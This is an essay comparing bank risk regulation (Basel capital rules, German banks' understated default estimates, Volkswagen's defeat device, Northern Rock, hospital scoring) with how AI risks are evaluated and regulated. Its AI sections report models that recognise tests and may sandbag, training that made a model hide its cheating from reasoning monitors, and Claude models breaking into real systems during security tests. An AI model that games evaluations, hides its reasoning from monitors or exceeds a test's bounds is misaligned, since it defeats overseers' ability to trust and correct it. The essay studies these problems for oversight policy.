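Banks lose some money on loans every year, and they cover these expected losses from interest and from provisions. Capital is for the worse years. Under the rules described in the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), a bank must hold enough capital that its losses have only a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding it in a given year. The Committee thus settled the risk appetite itself, publicly and as a number. The banks supplied the estimates:

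- PD, the probability of default, is the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a year.
- LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if that happens.
- EAD, the exposure at default, is the amount the borrower owes at that point.

Every bank that uses internal models estimates PD. Banks on the advanced version of the approach also estimate LGD and EAD. The formula for the capital required per unit of corporate lending, K, is:

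K = [LGD × N( (1 − R)<sup>−0.5</sup> × G(PD) + (R / (1 − R))<sup>0.5</sup> × G(0.999) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a point on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together, as they do when a recession hurts many of them at once. M is the loan's maturity in years, and b adjusts for maturity. The Committee set the rules for calculating R and b from PD.

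The N( ) term converts the default rate in an average year into the rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. Multiplying that rate by LGD gives the bank's loss in the bad year. The formula then subtracts PD × LGD, the expected loss that the bank already covers. The last factor raises the requirement for longer loans.

Suppose a bank has 100 million in corporate loans with a loss given default of 45 percent and a maturity of 2.5 years. The risk weight is K × 12.5, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8 percent of the risk-weighted amount. The risk weights below match those in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019).

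| The bank's estimate of PD | Default rate in the one-in-1,000 year | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 14% | 92.32% | 7.39 million |
| 0.5% | about 10% | 69.61% | 5.57 million |

The bank's required capital falls by a quarter when it halves its estimate, although its borrowers are as likely to default as before. A supervisor would struggle to prove the lower estimate wrong. In a portfolio of 200 equal loans, a 1 percent probability of default means an average of two defaults a year, and a 0.5 percent probability means an average of one. Even if 1 percent is correct, the bank will have one default or none in about 40 percent of years, assuming defaults are independent.

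### German banks and their borrowers

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, and Behn and colleagues used the central bank's register of large loans to check the estimates. Using internal models required expensive risk systems, so only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data applied to do so, but those 45 accounted for about half the loans.

Supervisors examined the models one portfolio at a time and often waited for more data before approving one. For several years, a bank therefore had some portfolios where its default estimates determined its capital, and others awaiting approval where it reported estimates that did not affect its capital. A manufacturer might have loans from two banks, one in an approved portfolio and the other in an unapproved portfolio. Both banks were estimating the manufacturer's chance of defaulting within a year, so their estimates should have been similar.

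Default estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when they counted toward capital requirements. This reduced the capital required for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Behn and colleagues calculated that using the default rates that actually occurred would have raised the capital required for loans in approved portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans in the approved portfolios, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier and weren't simply surprised by the financial crisis. They underestimated risk most where a lower estimate reduced their required capital the most, as with low-risk borrowers, for whom required capital rises fastest with the estimated probability of default. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower default probabilities than other banks did for the same firm.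 The gap appeared in every year up to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery.

When a bank's existing loans moved to the new approach, its estimates for those borrowers did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their numbers. The errors were worse in loans that banks made after the reform. By 2010, estimates for loans from the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans from the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, a loan officer may know something worrying about a borrower that isn't in the accounts, and has less reason to record it if doing so raises the bank's capital requirement. The researchers state that they are not accusing the banks of fraud.

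Supervisors had approved all these models. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and then check it annually against actual defaults. The underestimates were worse under the advanced approach, where banks had more discretion. They were smaller for the few firms with an outside credit rating, perhaps because a supervisor could compare the bank's figure with the agency's. Behn and colleagues concede that other interpretations are possible, and did not weigh the lost capital against the benefits of the reform, which may include more lending.

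### Trading losses and shared loans

Two American studies, which Behn and colleagues cite as confirming their results, measured the problem differently. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, examined trading, where banks report a figure called value-at-risk. At the 99 percent level, this is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The economists counted the days on which losses exceeded this figure. When a bank's equity fell, it had substantially more such days in the following quarter, so its reported risk was too low just when it had less money to absorb losses. The problem was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under stress.

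In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared the default probabilities that different banks reported for the same borrower. They used syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities than other lenders in the same syndicate. Across a portfolio, the difference could reach one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third.

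All three studies were possible only because the banks had to state their risk as a number with a fixed time horizon. The economists could then compare that number with the outcome, another bank's figure, or the interest rate.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

A company can also distort the results of an official test. In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected the laboratory emissions test. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. If these matched the test, the car ran its full emissions controls. On the road, the car reduced them and released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

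The laboratory emissions results were accurate, but Volkswagen's cars behaved differently outside the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, until regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation.

The German banks did not need a trick like this, because their estimates involved so much judgement. AI companies' tests are open to both problems, because staff have to interpret ambiguous results and the model may be able to tell that it is being tested.

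### Who designs and interprets AI tests

An AI company usually designs its own capability evaluations, runs them, and decides what the results mean. Most of the detailed evidence on how well this works concerns Anthropic, because it publishes long Risk Reports and lets METR review parts of them. This makes Anthropic easier to criticise than companies that disclose less, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's tests are worse.

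In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

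The August report raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating, so the change depended on judgement. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company was also less confident about automated research because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart.

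The argument about misalignment consists largely of claims with verbal probabilities. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It bases this on four lines of evidence, two of which it says make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Readers may reasonably attach quite different numbers to these phrases. The conclusion also depends on how independent the four lines are. If models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, the same error could affect several of the lines. Anthropic also included a review of the assessment written by its own model, Claude.

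In October, METR published a review of this part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

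This last finding is the closest AI counterpart to the German results, since the published evidence made the company look safer than the private evidence did. But it is far weaker, because METR still agreed with the rating, whereas the German banks' figures were wrong by a measurable amount. Anthropic had also raised its own risk rating voluntarily. Nobody has shown that AI companies systematically bias their evaluations, but researchers have lacked the data to run a study like that of Behn and colleagues.

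### How much outsiders can check

An outside evaluation may depend mostly on the company's own figures. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. The October review was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

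Access has since improved. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR used this access to examine automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. With its wider access, METR was less sure than Anthropic about this close call, which a company has a reason to decide in its own favour.

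Readers cannot fully judge which of them was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could still publish its overall conclusions. The assessment also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

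Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks the problem is more basic than access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and see which evaluators are too friendly. Anthropic's redactions show that current practice is far from this, at least where the evidence would also help competitors.

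A German bank had to state a probability of default, which could be compared with actual defaults. An AI company's rating of a risk as "low" is too imprecise to compare with outcomes, and two companies may use the word differently. Outsiders could get around this by applying the same test to several companies' models, much as Plosser and Santos compared different banks' estimates for the same borrower. METR took a step in this direction with the pilot assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs the same tests on models from different developers.

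### Models that suspect a test

An AI model that can recognise a test might behave differently during the test than in use. It might perform worse on purpose when the test measures dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better when the test measures honesty or obedience. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can, without any instruction from its developer, infer that it is being tested from clues in the task, such as an implausible company name or a password left conveniently in view.

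METR has raised the problem since its first review in this series, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the risk was low but thought that some misaligned reasoning could escape the tests. In March 2026, METR's main disagreement with another Anthropic report was that test awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment (METR, 2026). In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

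AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

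The 96 percent figure counts scenarios in which the model suspected a test, not ones in which it misbehaved or faked good behaviour. A model can suspect a test and still act exactly as it would otherwise, and artificial scenarios naturally arouse suspicion. But the suspicion makes good results weaker evidence, because at that rate only four in 100 scenarios show what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test, and those four may be unusual in other ways.

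Evaluators mostly learn about a model's suspicions by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, so they need that text to reflect what the model is doing. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that training can make this evidence less reliable. Their model cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to. When they penalised such reasoning during training, the open statements of intent largely disappeared but the model kept cheating, so counting those statements would have greatly understated how much it cheated.

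The mechanism resembles the one in Germany. Training rewarded the model for scoring lower on the measure, and the measure became less accurate. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure on models' written reasoning. Such pressure also occurs outside experiments. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

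Regulators caught Volkswagen because researchers had tested the cars on the road, and AI companies can examine records of what their models have done. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company then found a fourth. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

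In those tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Test awareness therefore creates a second risk, that a model wrongly believes it is in a test and does real damage because it thinks nothing is at stake.

### Back-testing and rare events

The usual protection against a model that understates risk in the company's favor is back-testing, which compares earlier risk estimates with what happened. It works well for daily trading losses because evidence accumulates quickly. Losses should exceed a bank's 99 percent value-at-risk estimate on only 1 percent of days, so an accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 breaches in a year of 250 trading days. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, a bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no penalty. Five or more raise the multiplier that converts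 the model's figure into required capital from 3 to as much as 4.

An accurate model would have five or more breaches in about 11 percent of years, so a few honest banks incur the penalty. If a bank has understated its risk and breaches actually occur on 3 percent of days, it would have five or more in about 87 percent of years. Supervisors can therefore usually identify a bad model within a year without knowing how it works. Begley and colleagues found that banks under-reported their risk anyway, but outsiders could see this in the record of breaches.

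There is almost no record of catastrophes against which to check a company's risk estimates. AI companies have had safety frameworks for about three years. Suppose that no catastrophe occurred in that time and that the yearly probability, p, stayed constant. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)<sup>3</sup>, which falls below 5 percent only when p is above about 0.63. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the three-year record therefore rules out only yearly probabilities above about 63 percent. Ruling out a probability above 1 percent would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and ruling out one above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000.

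Pooling the experience of several companies still gives only a loose upper limit on the risk. Five companies with three quiet years each have fifteen company-years between them, which would rule out a yearly probability above about 18 percent for each company. This assumes that the companies are equally risky and that their risks are independent. It also assumes that today's models are no more dangerous than those of 2023, which is plainly false.

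Bank capital rules have the same basic weakness, because nobody can check a claim that losses will exceed capital only once in a thousand years. Supervisors can still test the inputs to that claim. If a bank has 10,000 borrowers and estimates that 1 percent will default each year, supervisors can compare the roughly 100 defaults it expects with the actual number.

AI companies could do something similar by recording smaller predictions and checking them later, such as how many attacks their filters will miss or whether a model will fail a task that outsiders then give it. Anthropic has already had to correct one such estimate. According to ai.rud.is, the company later found an eleven-month gap in its filters against known chemical and biological weapons, and revised its earlier assessment of that risk for the worse. The correction showed that a specific safeguard had been weaker than Anthropic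 thought, but gave little indication of how likely a catastrophe had been during those months.

### Floors, leverage limits and simple rules

Bank regulators kept internal models after the crisis but relied on them less. The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, still calculate capital from estimates of default probability and loss. Under Basel II, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/48/EC* (2006) let banks use their own estimates but already set a minimum default probability of 0.03 percent for loans to companies and other banks. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to raise the minimum and withdraw the advanced approach for loans to large companies and banks.

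The same reforms added an output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard rules would give, even if its own models produce a lower figure. If the 100 million loan book is the bank's whole business and has a standard risk weight of 100 percent, the standard capital is 8 million and the floor is 5.8 million. A bank that estimates a default probability of 1 percent isn't affected, because it already has to hold 7.39 million. A bank that estimates 0.5 percent must hold 5.8 million instead of 5.57 million, and gains nothing by lowering its estimate further.

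A leverage limit ignores risk estimates. Basel III requires a bank's capital to be at least 3 percent of its total exposures, which is 3 million on this book whether the borrowers are governments or speculators. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England argued for such rules in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving the equations of flight. Haldane argued that complicated rules do badly under uncertainty because their many parameters fit the past too closely. Among about a hundred large banks, the simple ratio of equity to assets before the crisis predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio.

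Behn and colleagues also favour simpler rules that give banks less discretion. But a limit that ignores risk requires banks to hold the same capital against safe and risky loans, which encourages them to choose the risky ones. This objection led to Basel II, and it is why regulators use the leverage limit as a backstop to the risk-based rules.

The computing thresholds in AI rules are a partial equivalent of the leverage limit. California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the EU's of 10<sup>25</sup> don't depend on a company's opinion of how dangerous its model is, and are fairly easy to check from the hardware and the length of training. However, a developer that crosses a threshold mainly has to assess and document its risks. Crossing it doesn't limit what the developer may build or require particular safeguards. Computing is also less closely related to danger than a bank's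 equity is to its ability to absorb losses.

An output floor for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain size, whatever its evaluations showed. SB 53 contains nothing like this. Anthropic's promise to keep at least ASL-3 safeguards for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds comes close, but Anthropic itself assesses whether a model has reached them, whereas a bank cannot use its own model to reduce its capital requirement below the floor.

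Outside testing gives officials a second figure to compare with the company's. Credit ratings do the same in banking, and seem to have kept some risk estimates by German banks more accurate. AISI's pre-release tests already provide this comparison for some AI models. They would be a stronger check if lawmakers required audits, so that companies couldn't decline them.

Basel's penalty for repeated breaches has no close equivalent in AI. A bank whose trading model fails too often must hold more capital the following year, even if it blames bad luck. When Anthropic found the gap in its filters, it corrected its Risk Report, but no rule required it to add a margin of safety to its next estimate.

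## Risks that fall outside the top tier

Even a regulator with accurate figures has to choose which risks to focus on, and those it ranks below the top tier get less attention. The chemical agency can miss harm this way for three reasons. It may give a dangerous plant a low score and inspect it once in five years. It may correctly score 200 small workshops as low-risk, although together they pour more solvent into the river than any large plant. Or two plants may each release a harmless substance, and the two may combine into a poison downstream. Better scoring would fix only the first problem, because in the other two each site's score was already correct.

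### Northern Rock's light supervision

The bank Northern Rock became Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by borrowing short-term from financial markets instead of relying on savers' deposits. In August 2007 that funding dried up. The bank asked the Bank of England for emergency help, its depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised it in February 2008. About eighteen months before the run, a review panel at the Financial Services Authority had chosen its lightest form of supervision for the bank and extended the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008).

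The FSA's own auditors examined what went wrong and found that teams responsible mainly for insurance companies had supervised the bank until February 2007, and that none of the three department heads in charge of it had met its senior managers. Supervisors held eight regular meetings with the bank from January 2005 to August 9, 2007, five of them on a single day and two by telephone. Seven of the eight took place in 2007. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) gives an average of 43 meetings for the five largest retail banks, apparently over the same part of 2007.

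The review panel also had little information, because FSA procedures did not require supervisors to give it any serious financial analysis and they did not provide any. The auditors thought that such an analysis might have drawn attention to the bank's ambitious growth targets, thin margins and dependence on market funding. The panel marked few matters for close attention, one of which was the finance director's coming retirement.

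The FSA seems to have known that Northern Rock's collapse would do great damage. Moore reports that the bank was the only "high impact" firm without a programme for reducing its risks. According to US Embassy London's cable *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock* (2008), the bank was never in the high-impact class, but the FSA's own announcement compares its treatment with that of other high-impact firms. The FSA therefore probably misjudged how likely a collapse was.

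The auditors supported the risk-based approach and blamed the way staff had applied it. But that March, executives from several leading banks told embassy officials that the system itself had failed, because it did not move Northern Rock up the scale as its mortgage lending grew. The bankers' view is more convincing, since supervisors could follow the procedures fully and still bring the panel no financial analysis. The CFO adds that nothing in the process prompted supervisors to reconsider how much scrutiny the bank needed. But a correct score might not have saved the bank. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision* reproduces an announcement in which the FSA's board said that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

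Supervisors are often overconfident about firms' managers. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators back-tested their assessments and found that staff routinely overestimated the quality of firms' controls by about 30 percent.

### Scoring England's hospitals

A single failure can't show how often a scoring system goes wrong. England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), provides better evidence, because it scored hospitals and then inspected them whatever their scores. Its tool, Intelligent Monitoring, rated each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) on about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times and staff surveys. On each indicator, a trust got 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The CQC added up each trust's points, divided them by the highest possible total, and sorted the trusts into six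 bands.

*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections by large teams of specialists. It counted the three riskiest bands as high-risk and the other three as low-risk.

| Score before the inspection | Inspectors rated the trust good or outstanding | Inspectors rated it inadequate or requiring improvement | Share rated poorly |
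|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low risk | 10 | 43 | 81% |

The tool was right in 49 of 103 cases, or 47.6 percent. Predicting a poor rating every time would have been right in about 80 percent. The tool did a little better at finding the very worst trusts. Its riskiest band of 27 trusts included 6 of the 13 that inspectors rated inadequate, whereas 27 trusts picked at random would include three or four of them. A regulator that visited only the riskiest band would still have missed the other seven.

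Griffiths and colleagues offer several explanations. The tool gave every indicator equal weight, and an average for a whole trust can hide one bad ward. The inspectors may also have been unreliable, or may have judged things that statistics don't capture. The CQC may have used other information to choose which trusts to visit early, and this might have made the tool look better or worse than it was.

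In a follow-up, *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) tested whether better weighting would help. They had a statistical model choose the weights from the first half of the inspections. The model matched those ratings perfectly but got only 24 percent of the second half right, about what chance would produce. This is weaker evidence against the indicators than it looks, because a model with 57 indicators and only about 60 trusts can fit almost any pattern. The CQC has since replaced the tool with a system called Insight. It told Parliament that it had first studied which indicators were most strongly related to ratings (quoted in King's College London's *Improving big data to identify failing hospitals*).

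Hospitals produce far more performance data than AI developers do, and have done the same kind of work for decades. If 150 indicators could not separate good hospitals from bad ones, lawmakers should not expect much from a tier based on one or two facts about a model.

### Millco and Scatterco

A regulator can also rank companies correctly by risk and still send its inspectors to the wrong one. Black and Baldwin give the example of two imaginary companies. Millco has one site and well-organised managers who take advice. It presents 80 units of risk, and £5,000 of enforcement work would reduce that to 20. Scatterco has many sites and disorganised managers who resist instruction. It presents 90 units, and the same £5,000 would only reduce that to 70. A regulator that goes by the score spends its money on Scatterco and removes 20 units of risk, when it could have removed 60 at Millco.

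Black and Baldwin suggest that regulators also assess how readily each firm will respond, separately from its risk score. Raising the scores of stubborn firms would put the most resources into the firms least likely to change, while lowering them would teach firms that resistance keeps inspectors away. The proposal's weakness is that regulators often can't predict how much an intervention will achieve, particularly when accidents are rare.

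Capability thresholds rank models by what the models can do, so they have the same limitation as Scatterco's score. A cheap fraud filter on a weaker model with many users might prevent more harm than another month of testing the strongest model, but a company can't use the thresholds to compare the two.

### Small risks that add up

Most of the sites a regulator oversees are low-risk. In *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) studied how the four environmental regulators of the United Kingdom and Ireland dealt with such sites. One of their examples is the dirty water that thousands of farms release when they clean their milking parlours. Suppose a river can absorb 100 kilograms of a pollutant a week, and 300 farms each release half a kilogram a week. Together they release 150 kilograms, 50% more than the river can absorb, even though each farm uses only 0.5% of its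 capacity.

Officials can miss a large risk made up of many small ones, depending on what they score. Scoring 300 farms individually gives 300 low risks, while scoring the cleaning of milking parlours as a single activity gives one large risk. The British and Irish agencies mostly organised their work by activity because the law did, but this meant that separate teams might visit the same farm several times a year, each to look at one kind of pollution.

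Some sites are low-risk by nature, while others are low-risk only because their managers are careful, and a change of management can raise their risk. Black and Baldwin recommend distinguishing the two and asking whether each site's risk is stable or could grow. Northern Rock would have stood out as a firm whose risk could grow. Regulators can't study every small site closely, since the low tier exists to save that effort, but they can set one simple rule for all of them, such as a ban on draining milking parlours into streams.

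In practice, agencies give low priority to the risks they label "low", and their own interests can affect the labels. An agency may label only as many risks "high" as it has staff to handle. Where firms in higher categories pay higher fees, an agency short of money may move more firms into those categories. Regulators also use risk-based frameworks to manage their reputations as well as their resources, according to a 2006 study by Henry Rothstein and colleagues that Black and Baldwin cite. The risk to an agency's reputation can differ from the risk to the environment. Smells and noise, for example, do modest environmental damage but make residents furious.

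### Banks that each looked safe

Before 2008, financial supervisors examined banks one at a time. Suppose ten banks each keep £10 billion of similar mortgage bonds to sell in an emergency, and buyers will take £20 billion at close to the full price. An examiner who looks at each bank separately correctly concludes that it could sell its bonds. When house prices fall, all ten banks try to sell at once, £100 billion of bonds reaches the market, and the price collapses. Separate examinations miss this danger because it comes from the banks holding similar bonds.

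Black and Baldwin draw two lessons from the crisis. Supervisors need to ask how the wider economy could harm a firm, which for Northern Rock meant asking what would happen if the markets stopped lending. They also need to ask how the firm could harm everyone else. By 2010 regulators were making faster progress on the first question. The second was harder to answer because Britain divided responsibility among the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA, and because the risks spread through markets that no single country supervised.

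### Compute cut-offs

Lawmakers identify the most dangerous AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, with thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California and 10<sup>25</sup> in the EU. Two trends are making these thresholds a poorer proxy for danger.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less computing, so a new model can fall into a lower legal tier without being less capable. If the computing needed fell to a third every year, a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year, which is below California's threshold, and about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, which is below Europe's.

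The other trend is that computing used after the main training run now contributes much more to what a model can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that learned by reinforcement learning to reason before answering and performs better the longer it reasons. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming and mathematics, yet almost certainly took too little computing to meet the threshold in California's earlier bill, SB 1047. SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing customers use when they run the model, so letting a model reason for longer does not change its tier.

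The total is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers had to restart. They predicted that jurisdictions would give different answers, and this has begun to happen. The preamble to the EU Act counts the generation of artificial data, while SB 53 doesn't mention it. A developer whose model is near the threshold has a reason to choose the answer that keeps the model below it.

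Thresholds can also cover too many models. As chips become cheaper, ordinary models will pass a fixed compute threshold, and officials will have to read reports about systems that nobody considers dangerous. The European Commission can partly address the risk from models below the EU's threshold by designating them individually as posing systemic risk. But someone must first notice that such a model is dangerous, and officials examine low-tier models the least.

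### Europe's list of high-risk uses

For AI systems with a particular purpose, the EU Act ranks risk by use instead of computing power. Its high-risk list covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit, policing and border control. A provider can exempt a listed system if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or only prepares material for a human decision. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider that claims the exemption must record its reasons and register the system, which lets officials check the claim.

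The boundary is easy to misjudge. Software that sorts job applications by department does clerical work, but if it also moves incomplete applications to the bottom of the pile, a busy recruiter may never reach them, which in effect rejects those applicants. The provider is the first to decide whether its software is exempt, and it saves money by deciding that it is. Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties, so there is little evidence yet on how providers will use the exemption.

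Uses that aren't on the high-risk list carry few legal duties, however many people they affect. Companion chatbots aren't listed, although one may talk to millions of lonely people. General-purpose chatbots can also end up in a listed use without anyone deciding that they should. If a manager pastes fifty CVs into one and asks for the best five, that is a high-risk use, and the manager's firm may take on the legal duties of a provider. The firm probably won't know this, and inspectors have no reason to visit it.

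### Models inside the company and models outside anyone's control

Tiers that depend on a product's release can miss the models that a company keeps for itself. These may be its most capable systems, and they may have access to its code and computers. July's break-in at Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's own security tests, shows that harm can occur before a launch. The EU Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but its preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It is therefore debatable whether those duties apply to a model that only writes its developer's software. California's law is clearer. It requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of that risk.

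Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise the opposite problem. Black and Baldwin's distinction between sites that are safe by nature and sites that are safe because they are well managed applies here. A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests and close criminals' accounts. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies, so misuse is limited only by what the model is able to do. An open-weight model below the cut-off may be harmless in most hands, as most small models are. But a thousand small groups of fraudsters could each adapt it, and none would be large enough to come to a regulator's attention.

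### Agents from different developers

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also create risks across companies. Suppose five developers sell agents that order stock for supermarkets. Each developer tests its agent in a simulated market, where it sensibly buys extra when supplies look short. In the real market, each agent treats the others' extra orders as a sign of shortage and orders more. Shelves empty in some towns while food rots in others, although all five agents passed their tests. Agents from different companies could also fail together if they relied on the same underlying model, because one flaw would affect all of them, much as one fall in bond prices affected all ten banks.

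The shortage would be a systemic risk in the financial sense but probably not under the EU Act, because five mediocre agents could cause it. SB 53 is no better suited to this risk, because its duties apply to each developer's own frontier models.

These examples are hypothetical, and there is much less evidence of this kind of failure in AI than in banking. A developer can reduce the risk by testing its agent alongside competitors' products, but it can't know how thousands of customers will combine them. After an accident, each developer would have only its own part of the record.

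### Why regulators keep tiers

A regulator that abandoned tiers would still have too few people. When Griffiths and colleagues wrote, the CQC had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 49,000 locations, or roughly 35 each. If inspectors give a large hospital and a small dental practice the same attention, hospital patients get less protection. AI regulators have an even greater shortage of technical staff, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules covering too many companies would divert officials from the most serious dangers.

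A safety framework would also be a burden for small developers. If the framework and its paperwork cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 20 percent for a company with $10 million in revenue. The smaller company might give up, leaving the market to the firms whose models cause the most concern.

Less attention doesn't always lead to more harm, either. Black and Baldwin cite studies in which longer gaps between inspections had little or no effect on how quickly firms' compliance declined. Placing inherently safe sites in a low tier may do the public almost no harm.

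### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep a top tier but define it by company rather than by model. A developer would fall into it if its total yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a threshold, which in 2025 would have covered perhaps five to ten American firms. Regulation would then apply to everything the company does, including small models with surprising abilities, systems it uses internally, and its protection against employees who might sabotage it or steal its methods. American regulators of insurers and financial firms already work this way, because products in those industries change faster than rules can describe them.

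Under SB 53, which became law nearly three months after their paper, a revenue test selects the companies with the strictest duties, but the framework those companies must have covers only models above a computing threshold. A company as large as OpenAI could release another model like o1-mini without applying its framework to it. Removing the computing threshold for companies that already meet the revenue test would close that gap without extending these duties to any small developers.

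Company-based rules would not cover a start-up that trains a dangerous model cheaply, or people who adapt open weights at home. Under such rules, regulators would also go back to examining firms one at a time, which is how financial supervisors missed the risk building up between banks.

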